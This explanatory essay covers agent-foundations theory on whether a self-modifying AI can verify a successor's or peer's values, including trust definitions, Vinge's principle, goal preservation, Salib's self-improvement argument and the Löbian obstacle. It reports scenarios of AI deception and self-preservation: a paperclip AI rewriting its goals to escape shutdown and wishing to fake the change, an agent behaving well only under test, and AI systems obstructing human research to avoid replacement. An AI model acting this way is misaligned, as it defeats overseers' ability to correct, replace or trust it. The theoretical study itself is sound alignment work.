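# Whether a self-modifying mind can verify the values of a successor or a peer

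## What it means for one mind to trust another

Whether one mind can verify the values of another is a problem in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment theory that uses mathematics and logic to study idealised reasoners. The verifying mind may be rewriting its own program, designing its replacement, or bargaining with a mind of similar ability. In each case it must decide whether to rely on something whose actions it cannot predict. Formal work on the problem goes back at least to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. The problem matters for safety because a safeguard is of little use in a system that will later try to remove it.

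One example shows most of the difficulty. Suppose a program that has run a city's water supply for some years designs a better version of itself, which plans further ahead and detects patterns the old version misses. The old version could now hand over control. If the new version has the same goals, the city will have fewer shortages. If its goals are slightly different, it will be better at pursuing them than the old version would be at stopping it. The old version can't find out which is true by predicting what the new one would do in every future drought, because if it could make those predictions, it wouldn't need a replacement.

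An agent, in the usual sense, is something that pursues goals by acting. *Decomposing Agency* lists four features that agents usually have: goals, the capacity to act, an understanding of their situation, and the ability to plan. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The water program might give 100 to a year without shortages and 60 to a year with one dry week. It would then choose the plan with the highest expected number.

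A self-modifying mind changes its own program, and therefore its later decisions. Computer scientists call a version of this ability reflection. Amin notes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that reflection has long been hard to reason about statically (before the program runs), because in some languages the meaning of the code can change during the run. A successor is a mind that an earlier mind builds, or becomes by changing itself. A peer is a separate mind that the first one did not design and does not control. If the next city along the river has its own water program, built by another maker, that program is a peer.

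### A definition of trust

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust by what the trusting party would do with a free hand. The trustor trusts the trustee when the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. They add that such a claim needs a stated set of possible modifications. For a trustor that maximises expected utility U, the condition comes to this: for every change m in the set,

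E[U | leave the trustee alone] ≥ E[U | make change m to the trustee].

Whether one mind trusts another depends on which set of changes is considered. The old water program might have no reason to change its successor's goals but still have reason to correct an error in the successor's rainfall model. It then trusts the successor relative to changes of goal but not relative to changes of model. If the set is empty, the trustor trusts every other mind.

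Demski and colleagues define trust between agent-moments, where an agent-moment is an agent at the point of making a single decision. A mind today and the same mind tomorrow are different agent-moments, so one definition covers trust in a later self, a new design or a stranger. It also covers trust between people and machines, in either direction. A person may ask whether she would want to alter an AI system's decisions, and the system may or may not want to interfere with a person who is about to correct it. When earlier moments of an agent trust later ones not to need changing, the properties they share "tile", like a pattern repeated across a floor.

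The same paper represents a self-modifying agent by its policy, a table that pairs each possible observation with an action. A self-modifying action overwrites some of the entries. The paper assumes that each such action has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to use the iron. Comparing the two actions isolates what the agent gains from the change itself. If it does at least as well by pretending and then choosing well when the time comes, it has no reason to fix its later choices in advance.

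According to the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who trusts in the everyday sense accepts a risk of betrayal, and past some point, the more she monitors the other party, the less she trusts them. The formal definition doesn't include betrayal or motive, so a trustor that has read all of the trustee's code and found nothing to change trusts it as fully as one that never looked.

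The second trustor may be wrong. A mind can meet the definition of trust without having good grounds for it, and good grounds are hard to find even when no bad intentions are involved.

### Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle holds that a mind designing a more capable one must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new mind will do. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, opens with Vinge's recollection of the rejection.

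The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. But according to *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), they reasoned about how the program searched through possible continuations of a game and arrived at a well-justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win.

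That belief contains information that no forecast of the moves does, as a thought experiment in the same Arbital entry shows. Suppose that on each turn an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and she has no insight at all, she can give each one 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from her probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both players, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue because of what she knows about how each one chooses. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has a merit she missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder.

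Trust in a more capable mind has to rest on knowledge of this second kind. Such knowledge is unusually easy to get in chess, because the rules define winning and the programmers wrote the search themselves. A successor that manages a river offers neither advantage. The principle also fails in domains so simple and closed that the best play is already known, such as noughts and crosses.

In a comment below Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader objects that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle is about minds with limited time and computing power, and for such minds fully simulating a successor is self-defeating. To know everything the successor will do, the old water program would have to run the successor's whole computation on every situation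 the successor will meet. That takes as much computation as running the successor, and once the old program has the answers it can act on them directly, so it would be doing the successor's job itself. It would also need the successor's future observations, many of which depend on weather that has not happened and on actions the successor has not yet taken. The old program can simulate the successor in a sample of situations, but this only tests the successor in those situations and leaves its behavior in the rest unknown.

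Ordinary delegation works the same way. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a driver plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and trusts her later self with the details. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes the same point with a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way.

Standard decision theory has trouble expressing this because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it also knows which policy that self will follow, action by action, so it has no need for trust. In a 2015 paper, whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares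 judged that the usual expected utility framework therefore does not respect Vinge's principle. They also reviewed work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, an approach that faces its own difficulty from Löb's theorem.

### What "verifying values" could mean

If the old program cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, "verifying values" can mean checking at least four other things: the goal the successor states, the program meant to pursue that goal, the successor's behaviour in situations seen so far, or its behaviour in situations nobody has seen. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but a successor can pass one check and fail the next.

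*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest formal treatment. It describes a test, similar to a driving test, in which a human uses as few questions as possible to find out whether a robot shares her values. The paper represents values as a reward function, a rule that scores each state of the world. The robot is aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, its policy earns at most ε less than the best possible policy under the human's reward function. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

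The stated goal is the easiest to check. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify a rational robot's exact alignment by asking for its reward weights, provided that both describe the world by the same list of features and score states by a weighted sum of them. The tester can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers, if the questions are suitable. The robot is aligned if every policy that is best by its scoring is also best by the tester's. Their weights can differ, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy (doubling every score, for example, changes no decision). Both methods assume that the robot answers truthfully, so a robot that misreports its weights can easily pass.

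Checking the code closes that gap, at least in principle, because the code is what will run. The water program may find "minimise shortages" written at the top of the design and still have to establish that the planning code underneath does this in the sense intended. Deep Blue's programmers had this sort of knowledge about a search procedure they wrote themselves.

Past behaviour is the easiest evidence for a tester to get, but it is the least conclusive. Brown and colleagues note that exact verification is impossible for a tester who can only ask a robot what it would do in a given state, and that even high confidence may take several questions at every state. One reason is that a policy may choose a bad action with a small probability, which no finite number of questions can rule out. Another is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. Every policy is optimal for a robot whose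 reward function is zero everywhere, so such a robot could have any record of good conduct and still have no reason to keep behaving well.

The old water program cares about how its successor will behave in situations never seen, because it is building the successor for droughts that have not come yet. Nobody can observe this behaviour in advance, so a verifier has to infer it from one of the other checks plus an assumption. In the driving test, the assumption is rationality: if the robot maximises some reward function of the known form, its answers reveal something about that function, which can then be used to predict its behaviour in new situations. Under this assumption, Brown and colleagues offer initial theory in which the robot's policy in just two test environments, specially built by the tester, verifies alignment across an infinite family of others. But the theory assumes that being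 tested does not change the robot's behaviour. The inference would fail for a robot that behaved well only under examination, and whether to expect such a robot depends a good deal on where it came from.

### Successors and peers

A mind that designs its successor can choose a design that is easy to check, leave out parts it does not understand, and wait to build anything until it is satisfied. A peer already exists and chooses what to show. Evidence about a successor may be incomplete or hard to read, while a peer may have selected its evidence to mislead. A peer that wants something from the first mind may gain by showing a false goal, someone else's code or its best behaviour. The water program downstream, for example, has an obvious interest in appearing to want less of the river than it does.

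The definition of trust is also harder to apply to peers. Two minds with different goals would each rewrite the other to serve its own ends if it could, so neither could trust the other relative to all possible changes. The definition becomes useful again when the set of changes is narrower. For example, the upstream program can consider only changes to how its neighbour keeps their agreement about the river. If the neighbour keeps it reliably, the upstream program may not want to make any of those changes, even though the two disagree about who should have the water.

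In practice, a successor can resemble a peer. Demski and Garrabrant observe that much optimisation consists of searching a large space of candidates and keeping whatever scores well. If the space is rich enough to contain agents, the search may return one with goals of its own, which has an incentive to look aligned with the search that is selecting it. A mind that finds its successor this way has chosen a program it neither wrote nor understood, and faces some of the risk of deception that a stranger would pose.

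Even a designer who writes every line of code faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent whose conduct it cannot fully oversee. Demski and Garrabrant describe building a successor as an odd version of this problem, because the first mind has all the power in deciding exactly what the successor will be, yet the successor also has all the power because it is far more intelligent. They compare this to royal succession, or to an organisation that has to keep its purpose after its founders have gone.

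The principal here is the less capable party, and it may not fully know its own goals. The old water program has never had to decide how many dry days in the suburbs are as bad as one contaminated reservoir, and it cannot check the successor against a goal that it cannot write down exactly. The successor might be malicious, but there is also the problem that, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "we don't even know what it means not to be." The successor's position is difficult too, because it has to act in situations its maker could not have understood, for goals it can see are inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler, who can be made to seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions.

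## Whether a mind would want its successor to share its goals

The old water program has a reason to check its successor's goals only if it cares what they are. The standard argument that it would care comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro calls a tendency a "drive" if a system will show it unless something explicitly counteracts it, and he argues that almost all advanced systems will have a drive to protect their utility functions from change. An agent compares possible futures using its current utility function. A future in which its later self pursues something else will usually score badly, because that later self will not be working towards what the current function rewards.

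Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a random change or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it had wanted. Because a single bad edit can have this effect, he expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

He allows some exceptions, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a longer list. An agent can have goals about its own goals. For example, it might want to be motivated by compassion, and would have to change itself to become so. Storing a complicated utility function also uses resources, so an agent might delete a part that it never expects to use. Other agents can also give it reasons to change its goals. It might add a taste for revenge and reveal it to an enemy as a deterrent, or adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will deal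 with it. Others may also want it to have different goals, and reward or punish it accordingly.

In these social cases, changing its utility function can be part of an agent's best behaviour by its old function, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. This answers the objection that an agent already choosing the best behaviour by its old function could gain nothing from a new one. In their story, programmers are thinking of switching off a machine that values only paperclips. The machine could promise to respect their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switch it off. It would have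 preferred to fake the change, but judged that they would probably catch it.

### Whose utility function scores the future

Omohundro assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows with a formal model that whether an agent does this depends on its design. At each step, the agent in the model chooses an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

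Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but correctly predicts that the modified policy will choose its later actions.

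Suppose the water program can replace its utility function with one that scores every outcome 1. Let γ be 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. If the program keeps its goal, it expects to average 0.8 a year, for a total of 8. If it switches, its later self will have no reason to prefer one action to another, and its arbitrary choices will average 0.3 a year on the original scale, for a total of 3. The three kinds of agent evaluate the choice as follows, with totals counted from the year after the decision.

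| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 3 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches to a goal that gives it a perfect score in every possible future, because no policy can beat that. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may then care only about surviving to enjoy that score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no wish to change itself but sees no harm in it, and might damage its own circuits by accident. Designers are likely to build this kind of agent if they assume that it stands outside its environment and that its actions can't affect it.

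Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent hands control to will also act optimally by the original utility function. If at any step the agent considered a next policy that would choose worse in some situation that might arise, handing over would have a lower expected score than carrying on unchanged, so an optimal agent would not hand over. This holds for all optimal policies, even those that break ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

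The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what happens in the world, and that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. These assumptions exclude most of the exceptions above. An agent with goals about its own goals violates the first, and an agent whose enemies can read its utility function violates the second. The model also assumes the agent knows exactly which actions will change it and how. It does not cover tampering outside the agent. For example, a realistic chess player that refuses to rewrite its goal might still rewrite the chessboard program that reports its wins.

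Goal protection is a drawback if the designers specified the original utility function wrongly, because the realistic agent will resist their correction for the same reason that it resists a bad edit of its own. Researchers have also tested whether current AI systems protect their goals this way, but the theorem concerns ideal agents. It shows that such an agent would want its successor to serve its present goals, but not whether it could build one that does.

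### Whether to build a successor at all

A mind that wants a successor that shares its goals, but can't make one, may do best not to build a successor at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would be in this position. He starts from the usual case for fearing advanced AI: a mind of any ability can have any goal, almost any goal gives a mind reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and it is hard to give a mind exactly the goal one intended. These premises apply equally when the maker is an AI, so an AI that builds a more capable AI should worry too.

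An AI seems to have an advantage over people because it might copy its own goal into its successor. Salib sees two obstacles. The first is that a copied goal may refer to the wrong thing. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so a paperclip machine may come to value only the paperclips it makes. If it copies that goal into a second machine, the second will value only its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal. A goal about all the paperclips in the world would avoid this conflict.

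The second obstacle is that a trained system may not value what its training rewarded. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. A paperclip machine might similarly learn to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same reward, learned to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips but still fail by its maker's standards. The maker also couldn't simply copy its own values into the successor, because in current machine learning that information is spread across billions of parameters and is very hard to interpret.

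According to Salib, whether an AI would notice the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. He expects it to be able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved version. Most people can understand the risk, far fewer can advance the state of the art in AI, and there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved alignment.

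But Salib also says that people might keep advancing AI, perhaps with narrow tools that have no model of their own goals and therefore nothing to protect. His argument is about what a mind would choose if it could decide, so it gives little reason to expect AI progress to pause while people are making the decisions.

### How sure the mind would have to be

Even a mind that accepts Salib's argument might build a successor if it were confident enough. Let q be the probability that the successor shares its goals, V the value of a faithful successor, B the value of an unfaithful one, and S the value of not building, all scored by the mind's present utility function. Building is worth it when

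qV + (1 − q)B > S.

If V is greater than B, this is the same as

q > (S − B)/(V − B).

Suppose the old water program gives the city's future a score of 70 if it stays in charge and 100 if a faithful successor takes over. An unfaithful successor scores −200, because a very capable planner with the wrong goals could empty the reservoirs. The program should then build a successor only if q, the probability that the successor is faithful, is above 270/300, or 0.9. If the program is only 60 per cent confident in its design, the expected value of building is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, far below 70, so it should wait.

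Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival, the program downstream, will build its own successor first and take control of the river, which would be as bad for the city as an unfaithful successor. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 200 = −65, and the threshold falls to 135/300, or 0.45. The upstream program is no more confident in its design, but it should now build, because building is worth −20 and waiting is worth −65.

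The race lowers the threshold only because this calculation assumes that building first removes the threat. If the rival were just as likely to take the river whether or not the mind built first, a faithful successor would be worth only 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, and the threshold would go back up to 0.9.

The downstream program can make the same calculation. If both programs are 60 per cent confident, each should wait as long as it thinks the chance of the other building first is below one third, and build once the chance is higher. Both could end up building because each thinks the other might build first, although both would have been better off if neither had. Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure, which game theorists call a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone builds and one in which nobody does. He thinks AI systems might reach the second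 more easily than people would, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code.

Waiting can be a poor option even without a rival. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he takes this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But if a system can't obstruct that research, the prospect of being replaced lowers S and makes a doubtful successor look more attractive.

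Another reply to Salib is that a program could improve itself without building a new mind. It could add memory, buy faster processors or attach a better calculator, testing each change before making the next. The threshold for such a change can be very low. If an upgrade would raise the water program's score from 70 to 72, and a bad upgrade would lower it by half a point before the program restored a backup, q would only have to exceed 0.2.

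This result depends heavily on the backup. A program whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old version, because it would judge that version faulty by its new goals. If a bad upgrade went unnoticed and eventually led to the outcome worth −200, the program would need to be more than 99 per cent sure before accepting the same gain of two points. A change is safe if its worst result is small, and the size of the edit is a poor guide to how bad that result could be. Salib argues that even an increase in speed might alter a mind's goals, because a very fast mind would face different opportunity costs and find it awkward to deal with the slow physical world. This seems plausible for a human brain running thousands of times faster, but much less so for a modest upgrade. Small changes may also add up over many generations, even if each one passes its test.

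A mind might also find alignment easier than people do, which would raise q. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They might learn to understand and edit their own parameters, design a successor that is easier to understand, or test changes on confined copies of themselves. Salib limits his point about unreadable goals to current machine learning methods. The old water program could avoid both of the obstacles he describes if its goal is written out in its code and is about the city's water rather than its own output.

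Salib agrees that an AI able to align its successors would build them. This would not reassure people much, because the successors would share the AI's own goals, whatever those were. A simple goal such as making paperclips may also be easier to pass on than the complicated goals people would want an AI to have. If so, caution would hold back better-intentioned AIs more than others.

### When "the same goals" has no exact meaning

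The threshold depends on q, the probability that the successor shares the mind's goals, but for many minds there may be no definite answer to whether it does. Suppose the old water program's past decisions are consistent with treating one contaminated reservoir as being as bad as anywhere from 50 to 400 dry days in the suburbs. One possible successor uses 100 and another uses 300. Both are consistent with everything the old program has done, but they would act differently in a severe drought, and neither clearly fails to share the old program's goals.

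Omohundro expects a system whose goals are implicit in a complicated algorithm to state them explicitly before it modifies itself, so that later versions can follow them. But if several precise goals fit the system equally well, it has to choose one. New knowledge can force a similar choice. Suppose a program that manages a city's water supply measures only the water in the reservoirs. If its successor discovers that the reservoirs and farmers' wells draw on the same groundwater, it has to decide what counts as the city's supply, because the old goal doesn't specify that.

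Learning makes the problem worse for some designs. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to make itself stop learning. Suppose the water program currently uses 100 dry days and expects that years of listening to residents will move it to 300. Judged by the current figure, the later version will protect the reservoirs too much, so the program has reason to stop listening now. A different design would avoid this by giving the program a fixed goal of following whatever rate the residents would settle on. The program would then treat 100 as only an estimate of that rate, and freezing it would make the program worse at achieving its goal.

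People don't always try to keep their goals fixed either. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, although she may not particularly like children now. One could say that she is letting her goals change, or that she is acting on a broader goal she already had of becoming a parent. Whether her later self has the same goals depends on which description one prefers.

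Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, a preprint, considers a mind that can change the very standard by which it judges changes. Perrier represents the mind's operations as linear maps on a space of its possible states. An update U changes the system, a set of tests D tells its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, which means that [U, D] = UD − DU is zero. When an update alters the tests, U and D do not commute. Perrier proves that if R is built from D together with parts that the update leaves alone, then

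[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ,

where the A and B terms depend on how R is built. Unless the terms happen to cancel or vanish, U and R do not commute either. Updating the system and then asking it to describe itself gives a different result from carrying its old description through the update.

For example, the old water program might define a shortage as an hour of low pressure at the tap. An update changes this to a day on which a household gets less than 50 litres. The updated program can then truthfully report that it prevents shortages, even if households still have hours of low pressure that the old program would have counted as shortages.

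The theorem is about self-description and does not directly address utility functions. It does not show that the new standard is worse, and a realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe could still judge the new definition by the old one before adopting it. After that, however, the later version has no unchanged test of whether it still serves the same end. Perrier leaves open the possibility of a stable core that survives such updates, but shows that it would have to meet an extra condition that a typical candidate will fail. Some designs avoid this problem by keeping part of the system fixed. The Gödel machine, a self-improving program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, and Perrier notes that the background it uses for those proofs stays the same.

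## Trust based on proof, and the Löbian obstacle

If the old water program could prove that its successor would serve its goal, it could be as confident in the successor as in its own axioms, and it would hardly need to weigh the chance of a bad outcome. Proof also suits a mind that can't predict its successor's actions, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. A schoolchild can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding up every pair. Similarly, the water program might prove that all its successor's actions will be safe without knowing what they will be.

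Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, requires a proof for every rewrite of its code. It runs two processes side by side. One works on the machine's task, such as managing a river. The other searches for a proof that switching to some particular new code now has a higher expected utility than continuing the search. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function. When the search finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code.

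The new code can differ from the old in any way, including in how it searches for proofs. Continuing the search might find a better rewrite later, so a proof that the machine should switch now has to account for that possibility. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine would never give up a larger gain for a smaller one, as far as it could prove from its axioms.

But to judge a rewrite, the machine has to consider what the new code will do, and the new code will make further changes based on its own proofs. The machine therefore needs some assurance that whatever its later self proves will be true.

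### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving theorems mechanically. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a list of lines, each of them an axiom or a line that follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it.

The logician Kurt Gödel realised that a formal system about numbers can also describe proofs. If every line of a proof has a code number, the whole proof can be encoded as one number, and checking it becomes a calculation. "PA proves P" then means that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. Logicians write this as □P.

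A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. In his second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, Gödel showed that no consistent system with a mechanical list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such a system can't prove its own soundness either, because soundness implies consistency. Adding "PA is consistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA) as a new axiom produces a stronger system, but the stronger system can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so among the systems the theorem covers, only the inconsistent ones can prove that they are consistent.

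In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result, now called Löb's theorem. A system can prove "if P is provable, then P", written □P → P, only when it already proves P. If the system is sound, □P → P is nevertheless true for every statement P. Gödel's theorem is the case in which P is 0 = 1, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is another way of saying that the system is consistent.

The proof uses a sentence about its own provability. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P":

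L ↔ (□L → P).

The rest of the argument has five steps.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because L is equivalent to it. The system can also verify that it has a proof of L, so "L is provable" is provable too. Together these give a proof of P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Now suppose the system also proves □P → P. Combining the two gives □L → P.
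3. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
4. Since it has proved L, it can also prove □L, by checking the proof.
5. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

The argument works for any P, so a system that proved □P → P for every P would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A mathematician who works in PA can still believe that PA is sound by relying on an assumption that doesn't follow from PA's axioms, but a machine that acts only on proofs in PA can't.

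### How the theorem blocks a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply Löb's theorem to an agent with a goal G and a formal system T. In outline, the agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve G. The water program, for example, would open a sluice only after proving that this would keep the city supplied. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it will achieve G.

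Suppose the successor will follow the same rule and use the same system T. The old program can read the successor's code and prove the following:

- If the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b achieves G.

To approve the successor, it needs something slightly different:

- If the successor takes an action b, then b achieves G.

The old program can rely on the successor's proofs only if T proves the statement "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves will achieve G. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it means the old program would have to find a separate proof for each action the successor might take, which is the work the successor was supposed to do.

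This argument holds even when there is no deception or bad design. The old program knows its successor's exact code and would have the same trouble with a perfect copy of itself. Weaver (2013) describes a simpler case in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the machine's own axioms. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the proof will pass. The machine can also have this problem with its own reasoning. It might find a short proof that a proof of A exists, when the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

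The old program can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If T contains a system T′ and the assumption that T′ is sound, the old program can go from "T′ proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". But each successor then has one fewer assumption than the program that made it. If the first program starts with PA and a stack of ten such assumptions, the tenth successor will have only PA. Mathematicians measure such stacks with ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so even an infinite stack runs out after finitely many successors.

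The lost assumptions can matter even in ordinary mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever order she cuts the heads in. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA plus the assumption that PA's theorems are true can prove it for all heights. A successor that has lost this assumption will therefore be unable to prove some things its maker could, even though a mind usually builds a successor to get a better reasoner.

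### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, reduces the difficulty to two questions that a program X may have to answer: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a program Y, whose source code it is given, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on forever. Otherwise it is a loser. To set aside limits on computing time, the post gives X an oracle that reports whether PA proves any given statement.

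A program can win by saying yes to chocolate and refusing all successors. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it will reject a copy with a renamed variable. A more flexible program accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner. This program wins too, but it rejects even an exact copy of itself. To prove that the copy is a winner, PA would have to prove that every program it proves to be a winner really is one. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that every program is a winner, including those that refuse chocolate.

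Suppose X settles for a conditional guarantee and accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because this statement is trivial when Y is X. But it also accepts every other program, even one that always refuses chocolate. By the definition of a winner, if X is a winner, then every successor it accepts is a winner. So PA can prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves the statement for every Y.

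The post's solution is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. This version of X accepts itself, many modified versions of itself, and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

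X also wins. It can't lose in one step, because it always says yes to chocolate. If PA is sound, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps. The trick that defeated the previous version no longer works, because if X accepts Y and X can't lose within n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n − 1 steps, which is too weak to serve as the premise of Löb's theorem.

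The argument that X wins assumes that PA is sound, so it can't be carried out in PA. An observer who accepts PA can see that X is safe, but X has only established that Y is no closer to losing than X is. Such a comparison may be enough for a mind whose present design is good, but it doesn't protect the successor from faults its maker already has.

### Successors of equal strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a way to build an endless line of successors without loss of strength. Suppose an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all contain PA, and each has an axiom stating that the theorems of the next are true. An agent using T₀ could then approve a successor using T₁, which could approve one using T₂, and so on without end. No system would have to assume its own soundness.

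In this simple form the systems are inconsistent. They all have the same structure, so T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if every index in it goes up by one. T₀ also assumes that T₁'s theorems are true, so it can prove that its own theorems about ordinary arithmetic are true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves that 0 = 1.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attach a condition to each axiom. Tₙ assumes that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Checking the condition for any particular n takes a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the condition always holds. But T₀ can't prove that it holds for every n, so it can't shift all its proofs up by one.

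This repair depends on a gap between proving every case and proving the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could close the gap by proving "every case is true" whenever it proves "every case is provable". Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA can do so. For any number g, either g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and a calculation can show this, or it does, and the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, the system proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system also proves that every such case is provable. If it could then prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

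The repaired systems are consistent, but T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, because if it held for every n, shifting the indices would lead to a contradiction. A water program that reasoned in T₀ would never lose strength from one generation to the next, but it would believe that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

Benja Fallenstein's alternative, parametric polymorphism, uses one system for every generation. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the system knows nothing about, and an axiom for each statement P:

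κ > 0 → (□P(κ) → P(κ − 1)).

Suppose a successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ years. As long as κ is positive, the old water program can conclude that the action is safe for the next κ − 1 years. The lost year keeps Löb's theorem from applying, much as the lost step does in the chocolate problem.

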